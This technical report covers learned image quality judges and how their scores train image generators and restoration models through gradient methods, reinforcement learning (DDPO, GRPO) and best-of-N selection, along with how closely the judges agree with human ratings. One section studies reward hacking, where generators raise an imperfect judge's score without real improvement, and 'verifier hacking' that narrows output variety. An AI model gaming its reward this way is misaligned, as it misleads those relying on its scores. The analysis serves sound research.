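# Learned image quality judges as reward signals for image generation and restoration

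## How judges score images and how their scores train a generator

Image quality assessment is the branch of image processing that predicts how good a picture looks to people. A program takes an image and returns a score. Engineers wanted these scores so they could compare cameras, compression formats and restoration methods without calling in a panel of viewers every time. More recently, researchers have also used the scores to train image generators, adjusting a generator until its images score higher.

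Researchers call the scoring program a metric, a verifier, a scorer or a reward model, depending on its job. This report uses "judge" for all of them. Judges score three kinds of image: photographs with blur, noise or compression damage; restored images, where a program has tried to recover a clean photograph from a damaged one or has raised its resolution (super-resolution); and images generated from a text prompt rather than from a photograph. A judge that ranks one kind well can rank another badly.

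### What judges learn from people

Most judges are ultimately based on people's opinions of images. One way to record these opinions is to have viewers rate each image on a scale and average the ratings into a mean opinion score (MOS). *DISRQAD* (Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) did this for 14,000 outputs of super-resolution programs. More than 80 people rated them on a five-step scale from "very poor" to "excellent", with at least 13 ratings per image. In a pilot on 50 images, the average of 13 ratings ranked the images almost exactly as the average of 20 did (a rank correlation of 0.983). The raters saw neither the low-resolution input nor the original photograph, so an attractive image that got the scene wrong could still receive a high MOS.

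The other way is to show two images and have the viewer pick one. People disagree about such pairs, which limits how well a judge can score. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced the judge LPIPS, used five votes per comparison. If four of the five prefer the first image, a judge that picks the majority's choice gets 80% credit. Another human voter, who picks the first image with probability 0.8, would average only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²).

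### The families of judge

A full-reference judge compares an image with an original that it takes as correct. The oldest ones are formulas and learn nothing. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) works pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 · log10(MAX² / MSE)

Here MSE is the mean squared difference between matching pixels, and MAX is the largest value a pixel can take. SSIM (structural similarity) compares local structure, and its design draws on vision science. Unlike SSIM, LPIPS is learned. It runs images through a network already trained to classify photographs, takes the network's internal features and learns how much weight to give each (*Evaluating Perceptual Distance Models by Fitting Binomial Distributions to Two-Alternative Forced Choice*, 2024). It learns these weights from people's choices between two distorted versions of a picture, a kind of training data described in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness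 of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023).

DISTS starts from similar features but treats texture separately. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment* (2021) gives its formula, here without the indices:

DISTS(X, Y) = 1 − Σ (α · l + β · s)

The sum runs over the network's feature maps, with l measuring texture similarity and s measuring structure similarity. The weights α and β are fitted both to match human quality judgements and to tolerate resampled texture, so one patch of lawn should match another even though the blades of grass don't line up. *Image Quality Assessment* (2020), which introduced DISTS, therefore also tested it on textures, including 105 synthetic versions of 21 originals.

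All these judges need the original image. Restoration researchers usually have it because they damage clean photographs themselves, but the owner of an old snapshot does not, and no original exists for an image generated from a prompt. No-reference judges need only the image being scored. NIQE models the statistics of natural scenes and uses no human scores. MUSIQ and MANIQA are neural networks trained on people's ratings. CLIP-IQA uses CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, to measure whether an image is closer to a phrase such as "good photo" or to its opposite.

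A newer family of no-reference judges is built on multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. Q-Align and DeQA learn from human ratings to complete a sentence about an image's quality with a word such as "good" or "poor". The score is calculated from the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate words, so an image halfway between "fair" and "good" gets a score halfway between the two. Q-Insight and VisualQuality-R1, both from 2025, also learn from human ratings but write out their reasoning before giving a score.

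Preference models learn from choices between generated images, usually for the same prompt, and so mix two questions: whether the image looks good and whether it shows what the prompt asked for. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, took real users' prompts with four to nine images each. Trained annotators rated the images for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them. This gave 136,892 compared pairs over 8,878 prompts. For a prompt T with a preferred image x_i and a rejected image x_j, training minimises

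loss = −log σ(f(T, x_i) − f(T, x_j))

where f is the judge's score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between two scores enters the loss. A preference model's score therefore has no natural zero, and a single value means little until one compares it with others.

PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score) both learned from large collections of human choices. *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024) reports that PickScore's data came from a web application where users picked the better of two generated images, which gathered more than half a million images. Both PickScore and the second version of HPS are fine-tuned copies of CLIP. The LAION aesthetics predictor, which often appears alongside them, is simpler. It is a linear model on top of CLIP's features, trained on 176,000 human ratings. Training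 pipelines also use rule-based rewards that do not measure quality, such as an object detector that checks whether the image contains the four giraffes the prompt asked for.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model starts with random noise and runs a neural network on it, typically tens of times. Each pass removes some of the noise, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Flow-matching models, the dominant type in recent image generation, learn a direction from noise to picture and follow it in small steps. Unless randomness is added along the way, such a model turns the same starting noise into the same picture for a given prompt.

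### Passing the gradient back through the judge

Most learned judges are neural networks, so one can compute how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The chain rule extends this calculation back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. Training then adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the score.

Xu and colleagues built the first well-known version, ReFL (reward feedback learning). They took a generator that uses 40 denoising steps, predicted the finished image from the partly denoised image at each step, and scored the prediction. Up to step 15, every prediction scored low. From about step 30, the scores separated good images from bad. ReFL therefore runs the generator without tracking derivatives up to a random step between 30 and 40, then takes one step with tracking. It predicts the finished image from the result, scores it, and sends the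 gradient back through that one step. To slow overfitting, ReFL also mixes in the generator's original training loss.

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT, which scores the finished image and sends the gradient back through all 50 steps of the generator. To save memory, they stored only the input of each step and recomputed the rest, and they trained small added matrices instead of the full weights. Gradients through the whole chain could also explode. Their variant DRaFT-K sends the gradient back through only the last K steps, and they found that K = 1 made the most efficient use of computation. According to *Reward Score Matching* (2026), which puts these methods into one mathematical framework, the full chain gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient but needs too much memory for large models, while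 DRaFT-K uses less memory but gives a less accurate estimate.

Xu and colleagues report that training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results, so they pick a random late step instead. But Clark and colleagues got their best trade-off by training on the last step alone. Clark and colleagues' use of small added matrices may partly explain the difference, but the set-ups differ in several ways and neither paper isolates the cause.

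### Reinforcement learning from the score alone

Some rewards have no usable gradient. For example, a program that counts objects returns a whole number, and a commercial model accessed through an API returns only its answer. Reinforcement learning can still use these rewards to train a generator because it requires only the score.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated denoising as a sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image; the action is the slightly cleaner image that comes next; the reward arrives only at the end, when the judge scores the finished picture. This framing pays off mathematically. The probability of producing a given picture is intractable, but each single step draws from a plain Gaussian distribution, whose probability one can write down exactly. Their method,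 DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization), follows the gradient

E[ Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) · r(x_0, c) ]

where c is the prompt and r the score of the finished image x_0. In words, every step on the way to a high-scoring image becomes more probable. To show that any score would do, Black and colleagues also trained on the size of the compressed image file, in both directions.

Training a generator on a judge's score alone is less efficient than training on the judge's gradient, because the gradient carries information about every pixel and the score is only one number per image. Clark and colleagues raised the LAION aesthetic score more than 200 times faster with DRaFT, which uses the gradient, than with DDPO, which uses only the score.

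DDPO, ReFL and DRaFT all date from 2023. Research in 2025 and 2026 has moved largely to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method first developed for language models. Two papers brought it to image generators in May 2025: Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, and Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DanceGRPO*, who also applied it to video. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes explosive growth since then, across images, video, speech and 3D models. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from October 2026, sets out the loop in its generic form:

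1. Take one prompt and generate a group of G images for it.
2. Score each finished image.
3. Convert each score r_i into an advantage A_i, which measures how far the image stands above or below its group.
4. Adjust the generator so that the steps behind above-average images become more probable and the steps behind below-average images less so.
5. Repeat with fresh images from the updated generator.

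The advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

with std the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose four images score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Earlier methods of this type trained a second network to estimate what score to expect; here the group's own average takes its place, which saves memory. The division has a consequence that is easy to miss. Scores of 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.72 produce the very same advantages. If the four images are equally good and the judge's scores differ by a hair for some irrelevant reason, GRPO reinforces the irrelevant reason at full strength.

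The method needs variety within the group, but a flow-matching model's only source of variety is its starting noise. Both papers therefore add a little random noise at every step and correct the direction of travel so that the overall distribution of images stays the same. Liu and colleagues found that the reward climbed slowly with too little noise, and that with far too much, image quality collapsed and the reward fell to zero. They also found that training can use rough images. Generating with 10 steps during training, instead of the 40 used afterwards, reached the same final reward more than four times faster. *OP-GRPO* (2026) also aims to speed up training, by reusing samples from earlier versions of the generator and reweighting them to correct for the mismatch with the current one.

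Xue and colleagues usually combine judges. They compute a separate advantage for each judge and add the advantages, because raw scores from different judges are on different scales. They also compared training methods on an older generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, with HPS as the reward. The untrained model scored 0.239, DDPO raised it to 0.297, ReFL to 0.357 and their own GRPO method to 0.365. Because HPS also supplied the reward, these scores measure how well each method raised the reward and don't establish whether the images improved. GRPO scored only slightly higher than ReFL. Its appeal probably lies more in the fact that it doesn't need a differentiable judge and avoids the memory used by passing gradients through a judge when the output is a video.

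### The penalty for drifting away

GRPO has a built-in brake. For each denoising step it computes the ratio between the step's probability under the updated generator and under the version that produced the images, and it clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1. This keeps any single update small. It does not stop a thousand small updates from adding up, and for that many systems subtract a second term from the objective:

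β · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. π_θ is the generator in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Since each step is a Gaussian, the divergence is the squared distance between the average next images predicted by the trained model and the starting model, divided by twice the variance of the added noise. Moving away from the starting model improves the training objective only if it raises the judge's score by more than it raises the penalty.

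Liu and colleagues tested the penalty by training a generator with and without it on a rule-based reward for correct object counts, colours and positions. They measured image quality separately with DeQA. The starting model's DeQA score of 4.07 fell to 2.77 after training without the penalty, but only to 4.01 with it. Accuracy on the trained task reached 95% in both cases. They add that the penalised run eventually reaches the same reward but takes longer, so the penalty is not equivalent to stopping early.

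Xue and colleagues, however, saw little difference without the penalty and leave it out by default. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, accept that it reduces reward hacking but object that it limits optimisation and lowers performance. That loss was small in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where training on PickScore gave a final score of 23.31 with the penalty and 23.41 without it. In the same experiment, when the reward was a preference model, dropping the penalty left average quality scores roughly unchanged, but the generator's outputs converged on a single style. This may explain Xue and colleagues' finding, since average scores alone would not show that change.

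### Choosing among finished images

The third coupling, best-of-N, leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It generates several images, scores them all and keeps the best. Xu and colleagues did this with 64 images per prompt before they built ReFL. They said they moved on because best-of-N takes extra computation for every image requested, while the heavy computation of training is done only once.

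Some starting noises lead to better images than others, so Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, used extra computing to search for good ones. Their simplest method is best-of-N on random noises. A second method starts from one noise, tries N neighbours at a fixed distance, generates and scores an image from each, moves to the neighbour with the best score and repeats. A third branches partway through denoising by adding fresh noise to half-finished images, and continues only the promising branches. They also tried following the judge's gradient back to the starting noise. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, this required more computing than trying neighbours and showed no significant advantage.

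Scoring images early and abandoning the bad ones would save computation, but *Adaptive Inference-Time Scaling via Early-Step Latent Verification for Image Editing* (2026) reports that most judges are designed for clean images and become unreliable on noisy ones. Xu and colleagues saw this pattern in the first 15 of their 40 steps. Selection can also be combined with training. In one variant of DanceGRPO, Xue and colleagues generate a large batch and train only on the highest- and lowest-scoring images.

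### Reward hacking

Every way of coupling the judge to the generator selects for a high score. The score is a measurable proxy for the real aim, which is an image that people would find good. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that makes performance on the true objective worse. A slightly wider definition suits images better, in which the proxy rises but the true aim does not improve. Under this definition, a generator that learns to raise its score by adding a colour cast nobody notices has also hacked the reward, even though no viewer is worse off.

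The definition requires measuring both the judge's score and what people would think of the images. Training computes the score at every step, but measuring what people would think takes human raters or a second judge that does not share the first one's mistakes. Liu and colleagues checked their generators with four other automatic measures of quality and preference. When they trained with PickScore as the reward and left out the drift penalty, those measures showed no decline. They suspect that the measures overlap too much with PickScore to have detected one.

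Hacking can also occur without training. Ma and colleagues found that a search guided by classifiers, which score each image by itself, increasingly returned images that resembled one another, and they called this "verifier hacking". A judge that scores one image at a time cannot detect this loss of variety, because each image may look fine on its own.

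## How closely judges agree with people on photographs, restored images and generated images

A judge can help train a generator to make images people like only if the judge ranks images roughly as people do. Researchers usually check this before training the generator, by running the judge on images that people have already rated and comparing its scores with their ratings. Most learned judges agree well with people on ordinary photographs and less well on nearly everything else.

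### Rank correlation and linear correlation

SRCC, Spearman's rank correlation, compares two orderings of the same images. For n images without ties, where d is the difference between an image's two ranks,

SRCC = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose people rank five images 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a judge ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 5. Four of the ranks are off by one, so Σ d² is 4 and the SRCC is 1 − 6(4)/120 = 0.8. The judge orders eight of the ten possible pairs of images the same way people do.

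PLCC, Pearson's linear correlation, measures how close the scores themselves come to a straight line when plotted against the MOS. If people give five images the scores 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the SRCC is 1 but the PLCC is 0.89. GRPO uses the distances between scores, so training with this judge would give one image too much weight even though the ranking is correct. The correlations below are SRCC unless the text says otherwise.

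### Ordinary photographs, damaged photographs and AI-generated images

KonIQ-10k, a common training set for judges, consists of ordinary photographs with any flaws left by the camera or photographer. *MR-IQA-2* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 7,046 of these photographs for training and another 2,010 for testing, then tests on datasets not used in training. SPAQ holds 11,125 smartphone photographs. KADID-10k and CSIQ contain photographs that researchers damaged on purpose, and both reuse a small number of scenes. KADID-10k's 10,125 images come from 81 originals and CSIQ's 866 come from 30, according to *Toward Generalized Image Quality Assessment* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025). AGIQA-3K has 2,982 AI-generated images.

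The table gives the SRCC of NIQE, which uses no human ratings, and of three judges trained on KonIQ-10k. Li and colleagues took most of these values from earlier papers, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 means little.

| Judge | KonIQ-10k (photographs) | SPAQ (photographs) | KADID-10k (damaged on purpose) | CSIQ (damaged on purpose) | AGIQA-3K (AI-generated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIQE | 0.530 | 0.664 | 0.405 | 0.628 | 0.533 |
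| MUSIQ | 0.929 | 0.863 | 0.556 | 0.710 | 0.630 |
| DeQA | 0.941 | 0.896 | 0.687 | 0.744 | 0.729 |
| Q-Insight | 0.895 | 0.903 | 0.702 | 0.640 | 0.766 |

The three trained judges agree well with people on new photographs, with SRCCs of 0.86 to 0.90 on SPAQ. They agree much less on damaged photographs and AI-generated images. DeQA's SRCC, for example, falls from 0.941 on KonIQ-10k to 0.729 on AGIQA-3K.

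NIQE does equally well on the photographs in KonIQ-10k and the AI-generated images in AGIQA-3K, which suggests that generated images are not simply harder to rank. Having learned from ratings of photographs helps less on generated images. MUSIQ beats NIQE by 0.40 on KonIQ-10k but by only 0.10 on AGIQA-3K. The two judges built on multimodal language models, DeQA and Q-Insight, keep more of their lead, perhaps because those models were trained on a wider variety of images before they were trained to rate quality.

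Li and colleagues found further evidence of this when they trained their own judge twice, once in full and once with the part that processes the image frozen. Freezing that part lowered the SRCC on KonIQ-10k from 0.917 to 0.904 but raised it on CSIQ from 0.785 to 0.801 and on AGIQA-3K from 0.739 to 0.768. The differences are small, but they suggest that a judge's last small gain in accuracy on photographs comes with a loss of accuracy on other images.

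### Super-resolved images

Restored images pose a different problem from photographs because restoration methods introduce flaws of their own. The largest test so far is DISRQAD, a super-resolution dataset by Kukuzei and colleagues. They started from 10,036 sharp, detailed photographs and made eight low-resolution versions of each, at half and at quarter size, either plain or with blur, noise or JPEG compression. Fourteen super-resolution methods then enlarged these inputs. Ten use diffusion or flow models, and the four that don't are Real-ESRGAN, RealSR, SwinIR and HAT. People gave more than 205,000 ratings to 10,000 diffusion outputs and 4,000 non-diffusion outputs, and Kukuzei and colleagues compared the resulting MOS with the scores of 51 judge configurations. Some judges count more than once because they have several versions. LPIPS, for instance, can use either of two underlying networks.

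The median SRCC over the 51 configurations was 0.65 on non-diffusion outputs and 0.27 on diffusion outputs. Here are some of the judges individually:

| Judge | Sees the original? | Non-diffusion outputs | Diffusion outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPIQ-FR | yes | 0.811 | 0.397 |
| FSIM | yes | 0.758 | 0.386 |
| DISTS | yes | 0.751 | 0.232 |
| PSNR | yes | 0.630 | 0.257 |
| Q-Align | no | 0.813 | 0.415 |
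| Q-ReAlign-pro | no | 0.760 | 0.431 |
| DeQA | no | 0.770 | 0.324 |
| MUSIQ | no | 0.605 | 0.273 |
| NIQE | no | 0.360 | −0.077 |

Q-Align was the best no-reference judge on non-diffusion outputs, reaching 0.813. Q-ReAlign-pro, a newer judge in the style of Q-Align, was the best on diffusion outputs, reaching 0.431. Only two of the 51 judges did better on diffusion outputs than on non-diffusion outputs, and both were close to useless or worse on the latter. Learning from data gave little advantage on diffusion outputs, where FSIM, a formula from 2011, came within about 0.01 of the best full-reference judge.

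For full-reference judges, part of the drop may be because the raters never saw the original photograph. If a diffusion method produces convincing foliage that differs from the original, such a judge gives it a lower score, but a rater has no reason to. These ratings can't show whether judges detect invented detail, which is a separate question. DISTS did slightly worse than PSNR, even though its tolerance of resampled texture would be expected to help it here.

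The original photograph may also be the lesser image. Chen and colleagues ran a diffusion-based enhancer on 29,868 crops of photographs, made six versions of each, and had 240 people compare every version with its original. In 41% of the judgements the enhanced version looked better, and in 43% it looked worse. Chen and colleagues therefore designed A-FINE, a full-reference judge that doesn't treat the original as perfect. Its score for a test image y with original x is

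D(x, y) = F(x, y) + λ(x, y) · N(y), with λ(x, y) = exp(k(N(x) − N(y)))

where F measures departure from the original, N measures how unnatural an image looks, k is a learned constant, and lower is better throughout. When the test image looks more natural than the original, λ grows and naturalness dominates the score. When the original looks much better, λ shrinks and A-FINE behaves like an ordinary full-reference judge. The idea is sensible, but A-FINE's SRCC in DISRQAD still fell from 0.787 on non-diffusion outputs to 0.310 on diffusion outputs.

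No-reference judges don't have the excuse of a missing or imperfect original. They answer the same question as the raters, from the same image.

### Differences between individual methods

Agreement with people varied widely between diffusion methods, which the overall figure for diffusion outputs doesn't show. When SRCC was computed separately for each diffusion method, Q-Align's ranged from 0.178 for DiT4SR to 0.714 for PassionSR, and TOPIQ-FR's from 0.152 for DiT4SR to 0.587 for ResShift. The spread was much smaller for non-diffusion methods, where Q-Align's SRCC ranged from 0.633 to 0.769.

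A judge can therefore rank the outputs of one diffusion method about as well as those of a conventional method, but barely rank those of another. PassionSR, which compresses a one-step diffusion model by storing its numbers at lower precision, may produce a mix of good images and obvious failures. Such a mix would be easy to rank, though Kukuzei and colleagues do not test this. The average over ten methods is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will rank a particular restoration model's outputs, and anyone training that model needs to check the judge on them.

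### What fine-tuning changed

If judges fail because they were trained on too few diffusion outputs, training them on more should help. Kukuzei and colleagues fine-tuned ten judges on SRIQA-Bench and then tested them on DISRQAD. SRIQA-Bench, by Chen and colleagues, is the smaller dataset. It contains 100 original images and 1,000 super-resolved images, half of them produced by diffusion methods.

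Seven of the ten judges improved on diffusion outputs, most of them only slightly. TOPIQ-FR rose from 0.397 to 0.436 on diffusion outputs but fell from 0.811 to 0.694 on non-diffusion outputs. MUSIQ gained 0.035 on diffusion outputs and lost 0.108 on the others. LIQE, an older judge built on CLIP, fell from 0.279 to −0.028 on diffusion outputs and from 0.719 to 0.309 on non-diffusion outputs. Kukuzei and colleagues attribute this to training settings that would need tuning for each judge. Accuracy on KonIQ-10k, KADID-10k and SPAQ also dropped markedly.

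They had more success with a small judge that they cut down from an existing language-model judge. They trained it first on general photographs and then on SRIQA-Bench, mixing in some general photographs to preserve what it had learned from them. It reached 0.496 on diffusion outputs, better than any of the 51 standard configurations, and 0.729 on the other outputs.

Training on DISRQAD produced the largest gain. Kukuzei and colleagues trained the small judge further on the public part of the dataset and tested it on the private part. Its SRCC was 0.761 on 4,000 diffusion outputs and 0.890 on 1,600 non-diffusion outputs, so the ratings of diffusion outputs follow a pattern that a judge can learn. However, the test images came from the same fourteen methods as the training images, so the judge may partly have learned to recognise each method and assign its typical rating. Its accuracy on a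 new method could be much lower.

### A narrower range of quality

The drop from 0.65 to 0.27 may partly reflect a narrower range of quality among the diffusion outputs, because correlation depends on how much the images differ in quality as well as on how accurate the judge is. If most diffusion outputs are fairly good and the non-diffusion outputs range from terrible to excellent, a judge that makes equally large errors on both will have a lower correlation on the diffusion outputs.

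Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration*, showed this effect on PIPAL, an older dataset of 29,000 distorted and restored images. They divided the images into five bands by MOS and computed the SRCC within each band. LPIPS's SRCC was 0.612 on the whole dataset but at most 0.325 in any band. DeQA's was 0.747 overall and between 0.350 and 0.676 within the bands. Narrowing the range can therefore lower the correlation as much as in DISRQAD, even when the kind of image stays the same. Low correlations also occur without diffusion. PIPAL's images come from simulated damage and older restoration networks, yet Q-Align scored only 0.418 on the whole dataset, about the same as on DISRQAD's diffusion outputs.

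A simple model shows how much narrowing DISRQAD would need. Treat the judge's score as true quality plus an independent error. If quality has standard deviation s and the error has standard deviation e, the linear correlation between score and quality is

r = s / √(s² + e²)

Q-Align's PLCC was 0.758 on non-diffusion outputs and 0.487 on diffusion outputs. If e were the same in both groups, s, the spread of MOS, would have to be about half as large among the diffusion outputs to explain the drop. Kukuzei and colleagues do not report this spread for either group, but two of their other results are relevant.

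First, the judges' correlations fell by very different amounts. The correlation for the no-reference version of A-FINE fell from 0.623 to −0.001, and NIQE's turned slightly negative. A narrower range would lower every judge's correlation but could not take it to zero, so some judges must have made larger or different errors on diffusion outputs.

The second is the small judge trained on DISRQAD, whose PLCC on the private images was 0.879 for non-diffusion outputs and 0.773 for diffusion outputs. If the range of quality explains that whole remaining gap, the model above implies that the spread among diffusion outputs is about two thirds of that among the others. Q-Align's PLCC should then have dropped to about 0.61, but it dropped to 0.487. On this rough estimate, range accounts for perhaps half of Q-Align's fall, and real difficulty with diffusion outputs for the rest. The estimate is weak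 because it assumes that the small judge makes equally large errors on both groups, which nobody has checked. Still, it makes it unlikely that the drop on DISRQAD is purely statistical, or that all of it reflects a failure of the judges.

### The use of Q-Align to choose the images

Kukuzei and colleagues used Q-Align twice while building the dataset, and either use could have distorted the comparison.

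They first used Q-Align to pick the source photographs, keeping only those with a high score and plenty of fine detail. Diffusion and non-diffusion methods worked from the same sources, so this step cannot explain the gap on its own, but it could contribute indirectly. Diffusion methods may turn nearly every input made from a clean photograph into a good-looking output, while the older methods do so only for the easy inputs. If so, clean sources narrow the range of output quality more for diffusion methods than for the others, and including poor photographs might have made the gap smaller.

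Kukuzei and colleagues also used Q-Align to choose which outputs people would rate. The fourteen methods had produced more than 1.1 million images. The team described each image by its Q-Align score, its TOPIQ-FR score and a map of its visible distortions, then clustered similar images and took the most central image from each cluster. This tends to spread the chosen images over the range of both scores, which may favour Q-Align and TOPIQ-FR. Those two judges do lead their respective categories on non-diffusion outputs, but the lead could be genuine, because they were also strong in earlier work, which is why the team chose them. The selection of outputs is unlikely to have caused the drop, since it would raise Q-Align's correlation rather than lower it, and the team sampled both groups at the same rate, about one image in 80.

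### A preference for sharpness and contrast

A known weakness of no-reference judges may explain the part that range does not. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *ScaleResfusion* that these judges are biased towards sharpness, contrast and rich texture, so they can give high scores to over-sharpened images with local artifacts. They show outputs of TSD-SR, a rival super-resolution method, that beat their own on MUSIQ, MANIQA or NIQE despite altered faces, unstable exposure and damaged structures. This evidence is thin because they picked the examples themselves to defend their own method.

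Their benchmark figures are a little more informative. On the RealSR dataset of real low-resolution photographs, AddSR has the highest MUSIQ score of the methods they compare, but the worst PSNR and LPIPS. A low PSNR doesn't prove that people dislike an image, but these results show that the method with the best no-reference score can also be the one that matches the originals least closely.

DISRQAD is a more independent check because its ratings were not tied to any one method's success. Kukuzei and colleagues note that non-diffusion methods commonly leave blur, ringing and lost detail. A judge that rewards sharpness will mostly agree with people on such images. Diffusion outputs tend to be sharp already, and their flaws are odd textures and malformed structures, so extra sharpness no longer indicates a better image. The results fit this explanation. NIQE, which uses only low-level statistics,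 had a weak positive correlation with people's ratings on non-diffusion outputs and a slightly negative one on diffusion outputs. The correlation for its extension, IL-NIQE, fell from 0.396 to −0.229. Among the diffusion outputs, nearly all judges did best on those made from blurred inputs, where leftover blur is most likely. This explanation is still an inference from averages. A proper test would vary sharpness alone and compare the judge's response with people's.

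### Ranking similar outputs of the same input

All the correlations so far pool images of many different scenes. In training, however, GRPO scores each image against others made from the same prompt or the same damaged photograph. A judge therefore has to tell apart images that show the same thing and differ slightly, and its ability to rank a clean portrait above a badly compressed street scene doesn't help.

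A pooled SRCC can be a badly misleading measure of how well a judge ranks restorations of the same photograph. Suppose there are five restorations each of an easy photograph and a hard one, and people rate all five of the easy photograph above all five of the hard one. A judge agrees about that but ranks each set of five in exactly the reverse order. The squared rank differences add up to 80, so the SRCC is 1 − 6(80)/990 = 0.52. That is higher than any of the 51 configurations scored on diffusion outputs, even though this judge would reward a generator for producing the worse restorations of each photograph.

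DISRQAD cannot show how well judges do on this task because it has only about one rated output for every six low-resolution inputs, so few of its images share an input. Sheng and colleagues built FGRestore for this purpose. They took restored images from earlier datasets, covering super-resolution, deblurring, denoising, removal of haze and rain, and a mixture of restoration tasks. They then formed every possible pair with the same scene and type of restoration, which gave nearly 1.3 million pairs. They discarded pairs with a large difference in rating and pairs whose difference they estimated to be invisible, leaving 30,886 pairs drawn from 18,408 images. Trained annotators chose the better image in each pair, except where the original dataset's scores were already based on pairwise choices and could be used instead. Experts settled disagreements.

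The next table shows pooled SRCC alongside accuracy on these close pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Sheng and colleagues retrained the learned judges on FGRestore before testing them. They designed one of the judges, FGResQ, for this dataset, with one output that scores single images and another that compares two.

| Judge | Deblurring: SRCC | Deblurring: correct pairs | Super-resolution: SRCC | Super-resolution: correct pairs |
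|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.187 | 63.4% | 0.296 | 62.4% |
| DISTS | 0.907 | 84.5% | 0.482 | 65.8% |
| HyperIQA | 0.871 | 40.2% | 0.437 | 53.8% |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.867 | 76.5% | 0.244 | 57.1% |
| DeQA | 0.815 | 81.9% | 0.561 | 71.8% |
| FGResQ | 0.926 | 87.3% | 0.521 | 72.1% |

HyperIQA, a no-reference neural network, and CLIP-IQA have almost the same SRCC on deblurred images, but CLIP-IQA orders 76.5% of the close pairs correctly and HyperIQA only 40.2%. A result below chance may reflect a fault in the set-up as much as a weakness of the judge, but SRCC and pair accuracy also diverge on images with rain removed. There, DeQA had an SRCC of 0.507 but ordered only 42.6% of pairs correctly, while Compare2Score, a language-model judge trained to compare images, had an SRCC of 0.074 and ordered 79% correctly. PSNR shows a milder mismatch, as it is poor at comparing different scenes but noticeably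 better than chance within one.

On super-resolved images, even the best of these judges ranked more than a quarter of the close pairs in the opposite order from people. These figures probably overstate the judges' accuracy, because Sheng and colleagues divided the data by pair rather than by scene, so a judge may have been trained on scenes that also appear in the test set. An off-the-shelf judge used as a reward has had no such exposure to the scenes it scores.

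Human labels also become less dependable when two images are close in quality. Sheng and colleagues compared the MOS of paired images with people's direct choices between them and found that the two disagreed more often as the difference in MOS shrank. A judge that reproduced the MOS perfectly would therefore still misorder some pairs with similar scores.

FGRestore has one large gap. Its source datasets date from 2013 to 2022 and include no diffusion-based super-resolution methods. Kukuzei and colleagues tested FGResQ, a judge trained to make fine distinctions between older restorations, on DISRQAD. Its SRCC was 0.593 on non-diffusion outputs and 0.006 on diffusion outputs, so it had essentially no ability to rank the newer ones. The test pooled different scenes, so FGResQ might do better when comparing outputs from the same input, but this result is not evidence that it would.

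SRIQA-Bench is better suited to settling this. For each of its 100 photographs, people compared all 55 pairs among the original and ten super-resolved versions, with ten votes per pair. Half the super-resolution methods use diffusion. Chen and colleagues report that A-FINE outperformed the standard full-reference judges on it. Kukuzei and colleagues tested Q-Align on 110 of its images and found an SRCC of 0.624, but they drew the images individually, which gave about one per photograph, so the figure again reflects differences between scenes.

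Two other datasets could add to the evidence. ISRGen-QA has 720 outputs from 19 photographs, so each photograph has dozens of versions to rank. Five of its fifteen methods are diffusion methods. However, people rated its images one at a time, and Sheng and colleagues found such ratings unreliable for small differences. LL-Bench, from 2026, collects both ratings and pairwise preferences across several restoration tasks. For a restoration model trained with GRPO, the most useful number from any of these datasets would be how often an off-the-shelf judge correctly orders close pairs of outputs from the same input, reported separately for diffusion outputs.

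## Why an accurate judge can be a poor training target

A judge that ranks images as people do, even when the images are close in quality, could still make a poor reward. Researchers measure its accuracy on a given set of images, while training searches for images that score high. That search finds good images, but also images that the judge scores too high.

Selection alone has this effect, before any training. Take the simple model from the last section, in which the score is true quality plus an independent error, and assume that both follow a bell curve. If best-of-N picks an image whose score is g points above average, the image's true quality is on average only

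r² · g

points above average, where r is the correlation between score and quality. The rest of the gain is error. With r = 0.9, 81% of the gain is real. With r = 0.5, roughly Q-Align's linear correlation with people on DISRQAD's diffusion outputs, only 25% is.

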